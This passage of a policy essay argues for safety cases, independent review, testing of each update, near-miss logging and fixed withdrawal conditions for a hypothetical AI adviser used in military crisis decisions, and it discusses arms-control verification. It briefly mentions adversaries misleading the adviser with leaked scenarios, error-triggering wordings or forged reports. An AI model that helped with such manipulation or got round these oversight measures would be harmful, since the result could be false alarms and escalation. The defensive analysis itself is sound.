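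Full deployment with monitoring brings the benefits soonest, and it can reveal faults that no tester imagined. It suits tools whose failures are frequent and reparable, like translation software. For a system that could contribute to a war, monitoring might reveal a fault too late. Monitoring is also sometimes neglected. For a report published in October, the GAO interviewed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

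The evidence could support introducing the hypothetical adviser in stages for peacetime analysis, with a cap of 100 consultations and a second reader. Letting it draft letters and options in a crisis would require either the 75,000 clean trials or an exercise showing that the barriers still work under pressure. No evidence that could realistically be obtained would support letting it summarise warning reports while missiles might be in the air.

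### Who reviews the case

The people who wrote the safety case should not approve it. Model developers are also poorly placed to review it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that they set most of their own safety standards, and that military decision support is not among the subjects considered in deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. The National Security Agency has the necessary clearances and runs voluntary tests of new models under a June executive order, but the order concerns cybersecurity, so the agency's tests are unlikely to cover crisis summaries.

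The scenarios and the staff's results would have to stay secret, since an opponent could use them to mislead the adviser. The review could still be independent. Reviewers with clearances could come from a national audit office or a nuclear regulator, work from the full case, and report to a parliamentary committee. The government could publish the claim, the permitted error rate and the number of defeaters still open without revealing what the defeaters are. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator to make sure that such reviews happen and that somebody carries out the remedies.

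Reviewers also need to see which doubts the writers dismissed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording a reason for every doubt, or "defeater", along with the assumptions behind it and how much damage it would do, and taking particular care when someone dismisses one. If an officer dismisses "reviewers are rushed in a crisis" because last year's exercise went well, a reviewer who sees that reason can ask how many minutes each draft got in the exercise.

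Each approval should cover only one use. In late October the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study that will consider, among other things, whether a common authorisation could cover a commercial service across several departments and intelligence agencies, according to MeriTalk. A common authorisation makes sense for network security but would be a mistake for safety, because the same model may sort invoices in one office and summarise a naval confrontation in another. Khlaaf and West note that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

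### Updates, near misses and withdrawal

Testing every update takes time, and buyers are under pressure to update quickly. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants vendors to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release and treats this as a main criterion for buying. Tests for a small, well-defined use can be finished in that time. One copy of the adviser could answer 3,000 cases in under nine hours, and two officers could mark them in little more than a week. An exercise with 300 planted errors among 1,500 drafts would take 30 officers about eight hours each at ten minutes a draft. The original use, with 300,000 cases, would need six years of marking by hand. The old version should stay in service until the new one has passed, and the evaluator needs fresh scenarios each time, in case the vendor has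 trained on the old ones.

Near-miss reports are useful between tests. CSET recommends that military units appoint an officer to document AI incidents and report them upwards, as they already do for accidents. The job needs staff, and the Pentagon division that teaches its own AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to KJZZ. An AI adviser that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 consultations, and is consulted 100 times a year, would produce a near miss about once a century, so the log should also include lesser slips. A missing source, or a "possibly" changed to "probably", might occur several times a year. If such slips became much more frequent after an update, staff would have an early sign that something had changed.

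Conditions for withdrawal have to exist before deployment, because later the staff will depend on the adviser and someone will always have a reason to wait. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. The DeepMind reviewers add that a safety case should state which observed behaviour would make it invalid. For the adviser, the list might look like this:

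| What happens | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| The staff catch one dangerous error | Suspend use, find the cause and repeat the tests |
| They catch a second within a year | Withdraw the adviser |
| A dangerous error reaches a minister unnoticed | Withdraw it the same day |
| Officers spend less than ten minutes on a typical draft | Halve the cap until review times recover |
| The vendor changes anything without notice | Return to the last tested version |
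| Twelve months pass | Approval ends unless the reviewers renew it |

The top two rows follow from the permitted rate. An adviser exactly at the limit of one in 1,000 would make a dangerous error in about one year out of ten, so a single error is a warning but not proof that the adviser exceeds the limit. At that rate, two errors in a year would happen by chance only about one time in 200. Someone who does not use the adviser should decide whether to withdraw it. If the condition for withdrawal arises during a crisis, the rehearsals without the adviser will matter a lot, because removing a tool that people rely on can cause mistakes.

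### Do such standards amount to a ban?

The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, would object to much of this. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that in January he told commanders that "speed wins" and that they should measure adoption rates as a decisive variable. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him saying the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". On this view, a country that demands 300,000 clean trials has in effect banned the system, while its rivals use theirs.

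Speed is a real benefit of military AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days. But speed is a weaker reason to deploy a crisis adviser than a system that finds targets. A targeting team that falls behind may lose a battle, whereas a crisis staff seldom benefits from getting a false summary sooner. If a rival deploys a careless adviser, the rival's false alarms become more likely. Deploying another careless adviser in response adds a second source of false alarms without reducing the first.

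Khlaaf and West argue that weak standards could undermine the advantage the United States hopes to gain from deploying AI quickly, because unreliable models lead to military mistakes and give opponents new ways to attack its systems. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Newer models may well be more secure than the ones Rathbun had in mind, but deploying them faster would not show whether they are.

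The standards rule out some uses, including the adviser's original one, but leave others open, and the smaller use needs only 3,000 trials. If ministers still think that falling behind is the greater danger, they can raise the yearly allowance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and sign their names to the change. Every permitted rate then becomes ten times higher, and the original use needs 30,000 trials instead of 300,000. Anyone who argues for deployment on grounds of competition should have to argue for changing that allowance, so that the public can later ask who chose it and why. They should also show that doing without the adviser adds more danger than using it, and a rival's purchase of a similar system is not enough to show that.

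### Are the numbers worse than judgment?

The opposite complaint is that the calculations look more certain than they are. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists an open defeater in a worked safety case: nobody derived the case's 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how much confidence it deserved. The crisis adviser's allowance, also 1 in 10,000, is open to the same criticism. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The DeepMind reviewers tried formally scoring how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim, and found the discussion valuable but the scores not directly useful.

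The complaint is partly right. Suppose the safety case concludes that the adviser adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, but the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the staff would perform at the crisis rate and let a quarter of dangerous errors through. In that event the risk is 1 in 400. Averaging over both possibilities gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.00034, or about 1 in 2,900

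Most of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, which the headline figure leaves out. Reporting the adviser's risk as "1 in 10,000" without mentioning that chance would mislead a minister.

An experienced official who judges the adviser safe enough without a calculation has still assumed something about how often officers miss errors, but has not stated it. Calculation is most useful for showing which assumption matters most. A practical rule is to approve a use only if the decision would still hold with the least certain input ten times worse. For the smaller use, that input is the officers' miss rate. If they miss one error in 10 instead of one in 100, the permitted rate falls to one in 10,000, so the evaluator should run 30,000 trials instead of 3,000. If the adviser passes, the exact miss rate matters much less.

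People still have to judge whether a summary is dangerous and whether a list of options is fair, and no formula can determine how much risk of war a country should accept.

### What rival states can verify

A government's own standards don't constrain the AI systems its adversaries use. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They compare this with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which both sides could check. Nobody can yet interpret a model's weights well enough to predict what it will recommend in a crisis.

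Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue convincingly that agreements about such models could not realistically be enforced once the models were in military service. They extend this conclusion to all arms-control agreements, which goes too far, because inspectors can still count missiles and visit silos whatever software a government consults about its treaties. They compare the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same laboratories do civilian and military work. AI is likely to be even harder to verify, since it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

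They would start by agreeing which parts of a system, such as its code or logs, each side could share for inspection without revealing too much. They also propose studying whether monitoring the computing power behind military AI would be a useful check. Opening a system to a rival may expose its weaknesses, and a government could submit one model for inspection and install another. These objections are hard to answer. At a conference in November, OpenAI's Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, urged caution about how much the United States shares with China in any AI talks and what it can expect in return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

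Shared testing could help even without verification. Two rivals could jointly write scenarios based on the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and each could run them on its own system without revealing the results. A government whose system classified one of those false alarms as an attack would have good reason to fix it. If the two sides did exchange results, the bad ones would be more believable than the good ones, because a state has little to gain from inventing a failure. They should share methods and remedies but not the exact wordings that cause errors, because an attacker could use those wordings against the system.

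Governments can also make promises about conduct that don't require inspecting anyone's software. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* suggests that states explain the safeguards on their systems, develop some of them together, and commit to restraint in operations that target each other's AI. The last promise would be hard to police, but a government has a self-interested reason to keep it, because feeding forged reports to a rival's AI crisis adviser may cause the system to report that the government is attacking.
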